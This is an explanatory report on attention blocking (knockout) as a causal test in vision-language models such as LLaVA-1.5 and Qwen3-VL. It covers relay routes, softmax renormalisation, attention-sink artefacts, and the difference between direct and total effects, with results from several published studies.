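# Attention blocking as a causal test in multimodal models, and why redundant tokens produce null results

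## How visual information can reach a model's answer

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. Attention blocking, which most papers call attention knockout, is an experiment used on both these models and text-only language models. The experimenter runs the model on an input, prevents one position in the input sequence from receiving information directly from chosen other positions, and checks whether the output changes. In vision-language models, researchers have mostly used it to find out where and how information from the image reaches the answer. The results are hard to interpret without first knowing which routes that information can take.

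### From picture to sequence

Many open vision-language models have what *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) calls the "adapter" style. They combine a pretrained image encoder, a pretrained language model, and a small network that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can take as input. The usual example is LLaVA-1.5, from *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). Its encoder is a version of CLIP, which was trained to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors. Its adapter has two layers, and its language model is Vicuna. LLaVA-1.5 is old and weak by current standards, but much of the attention-blocking literature uses it because it is simple and anyone can download it.

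The encoder cuts a 336 × 336 pixel image into squares 14 pixels wide, which gives a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches, the count in *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026). It outputs one vector per patch. Inside the encoder, information can pass between any two patches, so the vector for a piece of car door may already hold information about the wheel beside it or the street behind it. The adapter then maps each vector to the width of the language model's word vectors. The resulting vectors are the image tokens, which take up positions in the model's input sequence just as words do in a text.

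The image tokens go in front of the question, as the overview *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes. For a benchmark question to LLaVA-1.5, the sequence is roughly a fixed system text, 576 image tokens, the question, the instruction "Answer the question using a single word or phrase", and a few template tokens, which the chat format adds to show whose turn it is. The model predicts the first token of its answer from the state at the last place in this sequence, called the final position. This is normally a template token. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026), for instance, the model predicts the first answer token from the last position of the header that opens the assistant's turn.

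The model produces its answer at the final position, whose own input is a punctuation or formatting token. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) blocked the final position from attending to itself, and the probability of the correct answer hardly changed. Any information about the picture at the final position must therefore have come from other positions.

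### How one position reads another

The language model keeps one vector per position, the hidden state, and updates it layer by layer. The LLaVA-1.5 version with 7 billion parameters has 32 such layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). Leaving out normalisation, the update for position $i$ in layer $\ell$ is a plain sum:

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

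Here $a$ is the contribution of the attention module and $f$ that of the feed-forward module. Since every layer only adds to what is already there, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. What one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them deletes it. The paper also points out that the stream at one position often holds information about other tokens, so by the middle layers the state at the word "car" may also hold information about other tokens in the input.

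Attention does the moving. An attention module consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head computes three vectors from every hidden state: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The match between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ sets how strongly $i$ reads $j$, and the value at $j$ is the content that gets passed along:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + M_{ij}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

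The softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ is a learned matrix that writes the result back into the stream. The link from $j$ to $i$ in a given layer and head is called an attention edge.

The term $M$ is the causal mask. It is 0 when $j$ is at or before $i$, and $-\infty$ when $j$ comes later, which makes the attention weight exactly zero. Each position can therefore attend only to itself and earlier positions. When an image comes before its question, no image token can depend on the question. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) shows this on Qwen3-VL-8B with one photograph and two different questions. With the photograph first, the states at the image tokens were the same for both questions in every layer (cosine similarity 1.000). With the question first, the similarity fell to 0.825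 by the last layer.

Some models follow the LLaVA pattern only in part. Gemma-3 lets the tokens of one image attend to each other in both directions inside the language model, and Qwen3-VL feeds visual features into the language model at several depths instead of only at the input.

Attention is the only module that links positions, since the feed-forward module, the additions and the final decoding step all work on one position at a time. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues start from this premise. If an edge has weight zero in every head of every layer, no information crosses it. An experimenter can block an edge the same way the causal mask does, by setting its entry in $M$ to $-\infty$. The image stays in the prompt, and the token positions, the network's weights and all other edges are unchanged. This looks like a very clean causal test. If the answer changes when a position can no longer read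 the image, then that reading mattered.

### The routes from a car to its colour

For example, a model might be shown a photograph with a small red car in it and asked "What colour is the car?". The car covers a dozen patches, about the size of the objects that Neo and colleagues worked with, and the model answers "Red". The colour information could have travelled from those dozen image tokens to the final position in several ways.

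- Directly. In some layer the final position reads the car's own tokens. It can do this in any of the 32 layers, and what it picks up in layer 12 stays in its residual stream afterwards, so an experimenter who closes these edges only from layer 20 onwards may come too late.
- Through other image tokens. The encoder may have spread the colour to neighbouring patches before the language model received anything. Inside the language model, image tokens that come later in the sequence (further right in the same row, or in the rows below) can read the car's tokens as well. The final position then reads the neighbours.
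- Through the question. The words "What colour is the car?" all stand after the image and can read it. The final position reads the words.
- Through the format instruction and the template tokens. These can read the image, and they can also read question words that have already done so.

The system text offers no route, since it stands before the image and the mask hides the image from it.

There is decent evidence that the patches around an object also help the model identify it. Neo and colleagues replaced selected image tokens with an average token before the first layer of LLaVA-1.5's language model, then asked 100 hand-picked questions about objects. Replacing only the object's own tokens turned a third of the correct answers wrong. Also replacing the ring of tokens around it, for an average of 33 tokens in total, turned 87% wrong, while replacing 40 random tokens turned none wrong.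 Because the tokens were replaced at the input, the information in the ring was there before the language model processed it. Either the image encoder had spread information about the object into those tokens, or the model could infer the object from its surroundings in the picture.

Abhinandan and colleagues call a position a relay token if it takes up content from an earlier part of the prompt and can pass it on. In their example, attention to the question is blocked, but its content still arrives in two hops, through the punctuation and formatting after it. An image placed before a question has far more possible relays, because every later token is a candidate. Content could also travel through a longer chain, for example from the car to a neighbouring patch, then to the word "colour", then to a template token, and then to the final position.

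Each hop takes one layer, so a direct reading of one car token can happen in any of 32 layers. A two-hop route through one particular relay can use any two different layers, with the first hop in the earlier one, which makes 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 combinations, and there are dozens of possible relays in the text alone. The architecture allows all of these routes, but experiments are needed to find out which ones a trained model uses.

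Zhang, Yadav and colleagues used attention blocking to trace the order in which visual information moves through the LLaVA models. In the 40-layer version of LLaVA-1.5, the question tokens take up general information from the whole picture within roughly the first four layers. Around the tenth layer, they take up more from the patches that show the object the question asks about. In the middle layers, the final position takes information from the question tokens, and about halfway through the network its state already decodes to the right answer in lower case. The later layers mostly capitalize the answer, turning "red" into "Red". Neo and colleagues, who asked LLaVA-1.5 to name objects, found that the final position also takes some information directly from the object's image tokens in the middle and late layers. The two findings are compatible because a model can use both routes.

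### Interventions and attention weights

Testing whether a model's output depends on some internal quantity requires an intervention. The experimenter sets the quantity to a chosen value, lets the rest of the computation run from there, and compares the output with that of the untouched run. The model computes the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ on every run, and people plot them over the picture as a record of which parts the model used. But such a map only shows the weights' values, so an intervention such as cutting attention is still needed to test whether the output depended on them.

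Before vision-language models existed, researchers already doubted that attention weights reveal what causes a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) showed that very different attention weights could yield equivalent predictions in text models of the time. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) altered the weights in trained text classifiers and reached the milder conclusion that attention noisily predicts an input's importance but is not a fail-safe indicator of it.

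The clearest cases in vision-language models are attention sinks, a few tokens that draw much of the attention whatever the question is. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) blocked text tokens from attending to the image's sink tokens and saw little change in performance, but blocking the same number of randomly chosen image tokens clearly reduced performance. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) found that about four image tokens per picture in Qwen3-VL-8B received 66% of the attention from the question to the image, at the layer where the effect was strongest. When the researchers edited the keys of these tokens so that they stopped attracting this attention, 99% of the answers stayed the same.

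This can happen because a position receives each token's value multiplied by its attention weight, and in most of the models with sinks, the sink tokens have very small values. In Gemma-4, however, the same team found image sinks with values of ordinary size, and there the edit did change the output. A heavily weighted token can therefore have a real influence or almost none, and the attention map looks much the same in both cases.

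Unlike blocking, which only takes information away, activation patching replaces it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the method as overwriting some of a model's internal states during one run with states saved from a run on a different input. In the car example, researchers could save the hidden states from a photograph of a red car, then copy them in at chosen positions and layers while the model processes the same scene with a blue car. If the answer moves from "Blue" towards "Red", the copied states carried the colour in a form the rest of the network could use. Because the two inputs differ only in the car's colour, the experiment tests for colour and holds the rest constant. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) uses the term more broadly, to include replacement with zeros, averages or noise.

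### The puzzle

A model's answer depends on the image, but it often stays the same when the final position, which produces the answer, cannot read the image. The dependence is clear from the main image set used by Neo and colleagues, which they built from pictures in which the model identified an object correctly but failed when noise covered it. Yet when Abhinandan and colleagues blocked attention from the final position of Qwen3-VL-8B to the whole image in all 36 layers, with the question after the image, accuracy on 250 yes/no items changed by 0.000. The intact model scored only 0.588 on those items, so accuracy had little room to fall. But Zhang, Yadav and colleagues used questions that their models answered correctly, blocked the same attention over nine layers at a time, and also found almost no effect on most question types.

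## Attention blocking step by step

To block attention edges, an experimenter adds a second mask, $B$, to the scores alongside the causal mask $M$. In the chosen layers and heads, the attention weights then become

$$\alpha'_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + M_{ij} + B_{ij}\right), \qquad B_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } i \text{ may not read } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

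The softmax takes the exponential of every score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. A blocked edge gets a weight of zero, as under the causal mask, and it also drops out of that sum, which makes every remaining weight larger. As Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, note, this renormalisation is automatic. If position $i$ gave the blocked tokens a total weight of $\beta$ in the intact model, blocking multiplies each of its other weights by $1/(1-\beta)$. (This is exact only in the first blocked layer. From then on the hidden states differ, so the queries and keys do too.)

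Suppose that in one head the final position gives a weight of 0.3 to patch A, 0.3 to patch B and 0.4 to the text, and that both patches carry "red". If the experimenter blocks A, the softmax divides the remaining weights by 0.7, which raises B to 0.43 and the text to 0.57. The total weight on "red" therefore falls from 0.60 to 0.43. Without the rescaling, it would fall to 0.30. If the experimenter blocks A and B together, it falls to zero.

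The same arithmetic gives a general rule. Let $\bar v_B$ be the attention-weighted average of the blocked tokens' values, and $\bar v_R$ the same average for the remaining tokens. Leaving out the matrix $W_O$, the head's output is $\beta \bar v_B + (1-\beta)\bar v_R$ before the block and $\bar v_R$ after it. The difference is

$$\Delta = \beta\,(\bar v_R - \bar v_B)$$

Blocking changes a head's output a lot if the blocked tokens had much of the attention and their content differed from that of the remaining tokens. If the remaining tokens carry the same content on average, the output does not change, even if the blocked tokens had 90% of the attention. So redundancy can hide the blocked tokens' causal role within a single head, even before information travels through other positions.

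A variant sets the weight to zero after the softmax and leaves the other weights unchanged. In the example, this would give 0.30 instead of 0.43. *VisiPruner* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses this variant to score how much each image token contributes to the final position. Papers tend to call both operations masking, so it helps to check which one an experiment used.

### The original experiment on factual recall

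Attention blocking comes from research on text-only models. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) named it attention knockout and took the idea from genetics, where researchers disable a gene to find out what it does. They wanted to know how a model completes a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". The final position has to combine the subject (Beats Music) with the relation (ownership), and it can get the subject only through attention.

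The experiment used two models, a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, and only sentences that the model completed correctly, about 1,200 for each. The researchers blocked the final position from attending to the subject tokens, the other tokens, or itself. They blocked attention in every head across a window of neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and slid the window through the network. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens lowered it by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. The researchers concluded that information about the relation reaches the final position before information about the subject.

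They also narrowed the source down to the last token of the subject's name. In GPT-2, the prediction usually survived when the final position could still attend to that token but to none of the others in the name. Blocking a set of tokens that included the last one typically reduced the prediction's probability by 50% to 100%. The earlier tokens had evidently passed their information on to the last one.

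Geva and colleagues warned that if a block covers only some layers, the final position may already have picked up the information in an earlier layer. They blocked a range of layers to make such a leak less likely, and argued that if removing an edge does damage, the edge is critical whether or not information leaked. That argument applies to positive results but not to null results. In their appendix, for example, they blocked the relation tokens in GPT-2 one layer at a time and saw no significant change, although blocking them over a nine-layer window had produced a large one. They suspected that the model processes the relation over several layers.

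### What the experimenter has to choose

Like Geva and colleagues, every later study had to choose which tokens to hide, which positions to hide them from, in which heads and layers, and when. Geva and colleagues use "source" for the reading position, while Zhang, Yadav and colleagues use it for the tokens that position reads. In this report, "source group" always means the tokens to be hidden.

With images, the source group can be the whole picture, the patches of one object, or everything except that object. If the group is small, neighbouring tokens outside it may still carry the same information. *CircuitProbe* (2025), a study of video models, therefore runs the test with the object's tokens alone and again with one or two steps of neighbouring tokens added. If the group is large, the effect may come from the number of tokens blocked rather than from what they contain. In the same study,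 blocking everything outside the object damaged the first answer token much more than blocking the object did. This might mean that the model relies on context, but the outside region also usually has many more tokens.

Blocking attention to the image can have little effect or a large one, depending on which tokens can no longer attend to it. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues found almost no effect when they hid the image from the final position, but when they hid it from the question tokens in the first few layers, the answer's probability fell by about 60% on average. *From Vision to Language* (2026) blocks separate regions of the text prompt from attending to a video, and *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) blocks attention at the level of single text tokens.

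Which text tokens matter seems to depend on their meaning as well as their position. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Anchor*, gave models a picture and a text that supported different answers, with an instruction to follow one of them. Blocking attention to the evidence from the words that named the picture or the text made the models follow the instruction much less well. Blocking it from the formatting instruction had minimal effect, although both kinds of words were close to the answer. An experimenter who tested only the formatting words would have concluded that text tokens have no effect.

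Most studies block an edge in all heads at once. If it is blocked in only one head, the others can still attend to the same tokens, so a null result is weak evidence. Selected groups of heads can still have large effects. Zhang, Xu and colleagues ranked heads by how far they pushed the model towards the instructed answer, then set the output of the top 40 (about 5% of all heads) to zero at the instruction tokens. On prompts that told the model to follow the text, the share of correct responses dropped by around 60%, while zeroing the same number of random heads made little difference. Zeroing a head removes everything it would have added at those tokens, so it is less specific than blocking the head's edges to the image.

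Attention can be blocked in a single layer, a sliding window of layers, every layer from some depth onward, or the whole network. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues tried windows of 1 to 15 layers in the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5, on questions that ask the model to choose between two attributes. They found no important direct flow from the image to the final position at any width. But even the widest window left 25 layers open, so the final position could have read the image in layers before or after the window. Wider windows also make the timing less precise. When the team blocked attention from the question to the image, narrow windows showed two separate dips, which merged into one as the windows grew.

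The last choice is when to block. A model predicts its first answer token from the final position of the prompt, so a block that starts with the generated tokens cannot change that token. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* tracks the timing with a step counter and reports how often the block took effect. If an answer ends before the scheduled step, the block is never applied, and counting that answer makes the average effect look smaller. The same issue arises in robot-control models, and *VLA-Trace* (2026) separates blocking while the model processes the camera image and instruction from blocking while it generates the movement.

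### Deleting, averaging and evicting

Researchers have several other ways to take image information away, and their results are not interchangeable with those of blocking.

Deleting the image tokens from some layer onward is equivalent to blocking every text position from attending to the image in that layer and all later ones, provided that the text keeps its position numbers. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues removed the image tokens from the last 20 layers of LLaVA-1.6-13B and found accuracy intact, with about 40% less computing time. Fan and colleagues found that the effect depended on the starting layer when they tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on GQA, a benchmark of questions about real photographs. Deleting the tokens from layer 20 onward lowered accuracy from 61.95% to 59.13%, while deleting them from layer 26 onward left it at 61.91%. So the text positions had received nearly all the image information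 they needed by layer 26, but not by layer 20.

Replacing a token with an average, as Neo and colleagues did with the patches of an object, leaves a key and a value at that position, so it still receives some attention and the softmax does not shift its whole share to other tokens. If the replacement happens at the input, it affects every token that attends to that position, in every layer, including other image tokens. It therefore tests whether the output depends on the original content by any route, while blocking attention from the final position tests only the direct route.

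When a model processes a prompt, it caches every position's keys and values so that it does not have to recompute them for each new word. In eviction, an experimenter deletes the image's entries from this cache before the model continues writing. By then the question tokens have already attended to the image, and the first answer token is already decided. Fan and colleagues removed the image from the cache in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, and accuracy on GQA, where answers are a word or a phrase, barely changed (62.0% to 61.7%). On MM-Vet, where the image has to stay available while the model writes, the score fell from 31.2 to 26.1. The GQA result is almost no evidence about whether the model used the image, because the intervention came too late to affect most answers.

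### Measuring the change

Geva and colleagues measured the relative change in answer probability. If the intact model gives its answer the probability $p_1$ and the blocked model gives the same answer $p_2$, the change is

$$\frac{p_2 - p_1}{p_1} \times 100\%$$

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues adopted this for images, and *Map the Flow* (2025) adopted it for video. Other studies report accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* defines the knockout loss as accuracy without the block minus accuracy with it. The loss can be zero even when answers change, for example if a block turns three right answers wrong and three wrong ones right.

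A third option is the logit margin. Logits are the scores that the model gives to all possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities, and the margin is the correct answer's logit minus that of a rival. Here is what the three measures would show for a model that chooses between two answers, under three imaginary blocks:

| | Logit margin | Probability of the correct answer | Relative change | Answer |
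|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 8.0 → 4.0 | 0.9997 → 0.982 | −1.8% | still right |
| Block 2 | 1.0 → 0.2 | 0.731 → 0.550 | −25% | still right |
| Block 3 | 0.2 → −0.2 | 0.550 → 0.450 | −18% | now wrong |

Block 1 has the largest effect on the margin and Block 2 has the largest effect on the probability, but only Block 3 would change accuracy. A confident model can lose half its margin and still look unaffected when measured by probability or accuracy. This matters for null results because most of these experiments use questions that the model answers correctly, often confidently.

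The margin also has a weakness, because someone has to choose the rival answer. That is easy when the prompt offers two options. Zhang, Xu and colleagues had two conflicting answers by design, and used the highest logit among up to ten wordings of each. For their blocking experiments, they combined the size and direction of the change in one number. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between distributions, to compare the probabilities of the two answers with and without the block, and gave the result a minus sign if the block had moved probability away from the instructed answer.

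### Attention sinks and other side effects

Besides missing a real cause, a block can lower performance even when the blocked tokens carried nothing the model needed. This happens mainly with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention but usually contribute little.

Sinks seem to exist because attention weights must sum to one, so a head that finds nothing relevant still has to put its weight somewhere. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes early tokens, which every later position can see, as the natural place for it. In a training experiment, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that sinks disappeared when a model had an explicit gate for turning attention down, which supports the view that models learn to use sinks to turn heads off.

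A head may give a weight of 0.9 to a sink whose value is close to zero, and 0.1 to all other tokens together. It then writes almost nothing into the residual stream. If the experimenter blocks the sink, the softmax multiplies the other weights by ten, and the head writes ten times as much. The model has lost no information, but its later layers receive a strong signal they would not normally get. This may well make the answer worse, which looks just like the effect of losing an important input.

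Geva and colleagues had this problem in their first experiment, where blocking the first position of the prompt did substantial damage whichever token was there. When they left that position unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. For the other tokens, a steady drop of about 20% across layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J shrank to less than 5%. The two-stage pattern remained, but a good part of the measured effect had come from blocking the sink at the first position.

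Fan and colleagues found a similar artefact in vision-language models. When they blocked attention from text tokens to image tokens in the first two layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, GQA accuracy fell from 61.95% to 57.41%. They then left one randomly chosen image token open and redirected all the text-to-image attention to it, and accuracy returned to 61.98%. One random token can hardly replace the whole image, so the drop came from leaving the attention nowhere to go rather than from losing the image's content. In the middle layers, blocking lowered accuracy to 51.73% and redirecting the attention to one token lowered it further, to 49.42%, so the drop there came from a real loss of information.

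This casts some doubt on the 60% drop that Zhang, Yadav and colleagues found when they hid the image from the question in the first few layers. They read the drop as a transfer of general visual information. They checked for one kind of sink by excluding image patches with unusually large vectors coming out of the image encoder, about 3 of the 576 per picture, and got the same pattern. But according to *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), those patches do not become the language model's sinks, which arise in a different way. Fan and colleagues also saw almost no change when they blocked only the left or only the right half of the image tokens in the shallow layers. Apparently any sizeable group of image tokens can absorb the attention, so leaving out three patches would not test for this. Fan and colleagues' figures come mostly from the 7-billion-parameter model, where Zhang, Yadav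 and colleagues also found a smaller early drop than in the 13-billion one. Running the merging control on the larger model, with the same questions, would help settle whether Zhang, Yadav and colleagues read the drop correctly.

Sinks are one case of a wider problem. A blocked model works with hidden states unlike those it produced in training, and its mistakes may come from that mismatch rather than from missing information. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Kang and colleagues moved 60% of the attention that went to sinks to the other image tokens. Doing this in selected heads improved benchmark scores slightly. Doing it in all heads left the model unable to respond, and it scored zero on all three benchmarks they tried, although no part of the image had been removed. Fan and colleagues found a milder effect. Making the image tokens skip only layer 26 lowered the GQA score by about half a percentage point,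 a larger drop than deleting them from that layer onward, even though deletion removes strictly more information.

Exempting the sinks from a block, as Geva and colleagues did, requires knowing which tokens are sinks. In text prompts, the first position is a safe guess. In images, the amount of attention a token receives does not reliably identify them. In models without image sinks, Zhang, Martin and colleagues picked out the tokens that received more than 100 times the attention they would get under an even spread. Between 25% and 86% of these, depending on the model, lay inside the box around the object in question. Exempting them would have left unblocked the content that the experiment was supposed to hide. Kang and colleagues use the hidden state instead. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, sinks have extreme values in two particular dimensions out of several thousand, and the relevant image tokens do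 not.

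## Direct effect and total effect: what cutting the final position's view tests

An image can influence a model's answer by several routes, and blocking attention from the final position to the image removes only one of them. If the answer stays the same under this block, the image may still have affected it.

Statisticians who study causal mediation distinguish total effects from direct effects. The total effect of a group of tokens is the change in the output when the group's content can't influence the output by any route. The direct effect is the change when the final position can't attend to the group, but all other positions retain any information they got from it.

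For a whole image placed before the question, the routes reduce to two:

$$\text{image} \rightarrow \text{text} \rightarrow \text{final position} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{image} \rightarrow \text{final position}$$

"Text" stands for every text token between the image and the final position. Let $Y(d,t)$ be the logit margin of the correct answer, where $d$ is 1 if the final position can read the image and 0 if it cannot, and $t$ is the same for the text tokens. Then

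$$\text{direct} = Y(1,1) - Y(0,1), \qquad \text{total} = Y(1,1) - Y(0,0)$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{total} - \text{direct} = Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)$$

This difference is what the text tokens contribute when only they can see the image. A direct effect of zero means that they are enough to keep the margin where it was, and the total effect can still be large. Here are three imaginary models that all lose their whole margin without the image:

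| How the model gets the colour of the car | Intact | Image hidden from the final position | Image hidden from the text tokens | Image hidden from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It adds up what the two routes deliver | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| It uses only the route through the text | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| It uses both routes, and either is enough | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The total effect is 8 in every row, but the direct effect is 3 in the top row and 0 in the other two. So hiding the image from the final position cannot distinguish a model that never reads the image directly from one that reads it directly but also has a copy of the information in the text. Even the top row gives a null result when the effect is measured by accuracy.

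Because of the causal mask, no other position in the prompt can attend to the final one, so blocking the final position's view of the image leaves the hidden states at all other positions unchanged. The text tokens keep everything they took from the image. The block therefore estimates the image's direct effect on the final position but not its total effect, which also includes information that arrives through the text tokens.

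### What the cut leaves open

Abhinandan and colleagues warn that their block does not measure total access, only what the final position gains by attending directly to the blocked tokens, beyond what reaches it through relay tokens. When they blocked the final position of Qwen3-VL-8B from attending to a question placed after the image, accuracy fell from 0.588 to 0.532. They attribute the fact that the loss was only partial to relays. This is weak evidence, since guessing on yes/no items gives about 0.5, and 0.532 is only about eight of the 250 items above that. The architecture does allow relaying, however.

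When only part of the image is hidden, other image tokens can also act as relays. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) blocks attention between the text and selected image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and points out that the remaining image tokens can still read the hidden ones. Hiding a car's patches from every text token therefore does not measure the car's total effect, because a neighbouring patch may pass on the car's colour. To measure it, the experimenter would also have to block other image tokens from reading the car's patches, or replace the patches' content before the first layer. Hiding the whole image is simpler, because no image information gets through if no later position can read any image token in any layer.

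Only a block in every layer covers the full direct effect. *Map the Flow* uses windows of nine layers because information got around narrower ones.

### Short answers: the LLaVA experiments

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues tested the routes separately. They chose six types of GQA question that LLaVA-1.5-13B usually answered correctly, and collected 5,525 image-question pairs. Three types ask the model to choose between two attributes, two categories or two spatial relations, as in "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?". The others ask what two objects have in common, whether either of two things is present, and which part of the picture something is in. They then blocked attention in nine consecutive layers at a time, moving this window through the network.

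Hiding the image from the final position had almost no effect, except that it slightly lowered the answer's probability on questions about where something is. Hiding the question from the final position lowered that probability by up to about 30%, in the middle layers. Hiding the image from the question tokens had the largest effect. After the early drop of 60%, the probability dropped again around the tenth layer, by about 21% on four of the six question types and by less on questions about common features and about presence.

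This pattern fits a text-mediated pathway, from the image through the question tokens to the final position. The researchers call the image's direct influence negligible next to its indirect effects. But none of their three blocks measures the total effect. When the question tokens are blocked from attending to the image, the final position and the template tokens can still attend to it, and nothing is blocked in layers outside the window. The 30% figure also combines two losses, because the question tokens carry both the question itself and information from the image.

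A side experiment makes it less likely that the null result for the final position comes from an insensitive method. The team gave Vicuna, the language model from which LLaVA-1.5 was built, detailed written captions instead of images and blocked attention in the same way on two question types. They found a direct flow from the caption to the final position in the lower layers, so the method can detect such a flow when a description comes before the question. The comparison is loose, though, because Vicuna had not gone through LLaVA's visual training.

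The main results held up in three other LLaVA models, including the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, and on two benchmarks that require outside knowledge.

### Long descriptions

Describing an image requires much more information from it than giving a one-word answer. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, gave 80 photographs to InternVL2-76B with the instruction "describe the image". They then hid the image from the generated tokens, the instruction tokens, or both.

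To score the results, they had another language model list the objects in the intact model's description and in the blocked model's description. They compared the lists using an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of the blocked model's objects that the intact model also mentioned and the share of the intact model's objects that the blocked model still mentioned. The score measures how well the two descriptions agree, not whether either is true. In practice, it reaches at most about 0.8 because the listing is noisy.

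When the image was hidden from the generated tokens in all layers, the model still described the pictures, with an average F1 of 0.4. It included the main objects but omitted details or got them wrong. For a photograph of pigeons around a bagel, it mentioned a pigeon but no bagel. In another description, it changed a man's white service cap to black. When the image was hidden from the instruction tokens, F1 fell to zero, and the model's reply was an apology that it could not describe images.

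The fall from about 0.8 to 0.4 is a substantial direct effect, and the remaining 0.4 must have come through positions in the prompt. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues made a slightly different cut. Their block applies to generated tokens, so it cannot affect the first word of the description.

The researchers took the zero as proof that the instruction tokens hold an essential summary of the image. That conclusion may be too strong. If the instruction tokens in their experiment included the end of the prompt, the model had to choose its first word without any visual information. Once it had begun with an apology, it would probably have continued apologizing whatever image information the later tokens had access to. An experimenter could check this by supplying the first few words of the description and applying the same block.

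Kaduri and colleagues also tested what the instruction tokens hold. They saved those tokens' states from the description task, removed the image, and asked the model yes/no questions from the MME benchmark, on which random guessing would be right about half the time.

| Question about | Whole image available | Only the saved instruction tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Type of scene | 83.5% | 73.5% |
| Artworks | 86.9% | 72.5% |
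| Number of objects | 81.7% | 46.7% |
| Colour | 86.7% | 46.7% |

The instruction tokens had kept the gist of the picture but no usable information about numbers or colours. However, they attended to the image before the question about colour appeared. The tokens of a question that names the car might encode its colour, so these figures do not establish a general limit on what relay tokens can carry.

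Access to the image in the middle of the network was nearly enough by itself. When the team allowed attention to the image only in layers 20 to 40, about a quarter of the network, F1 was between 0.75 and 0.81 in all three configurations. This result fits poorly with the large early drop in LLaVA-1.5-13B and is another reason for caution in interpreting that drop as lost visual information.

### Both effects on the same questions

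Neo and colleagues provide the best comparison of total and direct effect because they measured both on the same questions with the same model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. They used 100 photographs with questions such as "What is on the bed?" and started the model's reply with "It is a", so that the next token had to name the object.

They estimated the total effect by replacing image tokens with an average token. To estimate the direct effect, they left the image tokens unchanged and blocked the final position from attending to them in every layer.

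| Image tokens | Replaced at the input: correct answers lost | Hidden from the final position in all layers: performance lost |
|---|---|---|
| The object | 33.3% | 18% |
| The object and one ring of neighbours | 86.7% | 33% |
| The object and two rings of neighbours | 92.2% | 32% |
| Everything except the object and one ring | not tested | 18% |
| Register tokens | 3.3% | not tested |
| 40 random tokens | 0% | not tested |
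| 250 random tokens | 16.7% | not tested |

The percentages in the replacement column are all multiples of one ninetieth, so the model probably answered 90 of the 100 questions correctly before any intervention. Replacing the object and its immediate neighbours would then have made 78 of those 90 answers wrong. Hiding the same tokens from the final position left 67% of performance, so about 60 answers stayed correct.

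The baselines show that the large total effect depends on which tokens the team replaced. Replacing even 250 random tokens broke only a sixth of the answers. Replacing the register tokens, the few patches with unusually large vectors, broke about three, although some researchers think these patches hold a summary of the whole picture. Replacing 40 tokens chosen with integrated gradients, which estimates how much each input contributes to an output, broke half of the answers, compared with 87% for the object and its ring.

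For the object and its ring, the two estimates are 54 points apart. Most of that gap presumably reflects information that reached the final position through other positions, since text tokens and later image tokens could still attend to the object when the final position could not. But 33 out of 87 is not the share of the information that travels directly. As the imaginary models above show, when routes duplicate one another, cutting one of them understates what it normally carries. The two interventions also treat the remaining attention differently.

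Adding the ring of neighbouring patches to the object raised the total effect by 53 points but the direct effect by only 15. These patches are evidently important to the answer, but the final position does not have to attend to them directly.

Blocking the object and its ring in all layers reduced performance by 33%, while blocking them in any of five overlapping windows of ten or eleven layers reduced it by much less. Performance did not change in the earliest window, and it fell by 10% in the middle one, by 18% in layers 15 to 24, and by 11% in the last. A study that used only windows would have underestimated the direct effect by nearly half.

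Hiding everything except the object and its ring hurt performance most in the first ten layers, lowering it by 12%. Neo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model gathers context early. The loss of attention sinks could also explain the drop, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

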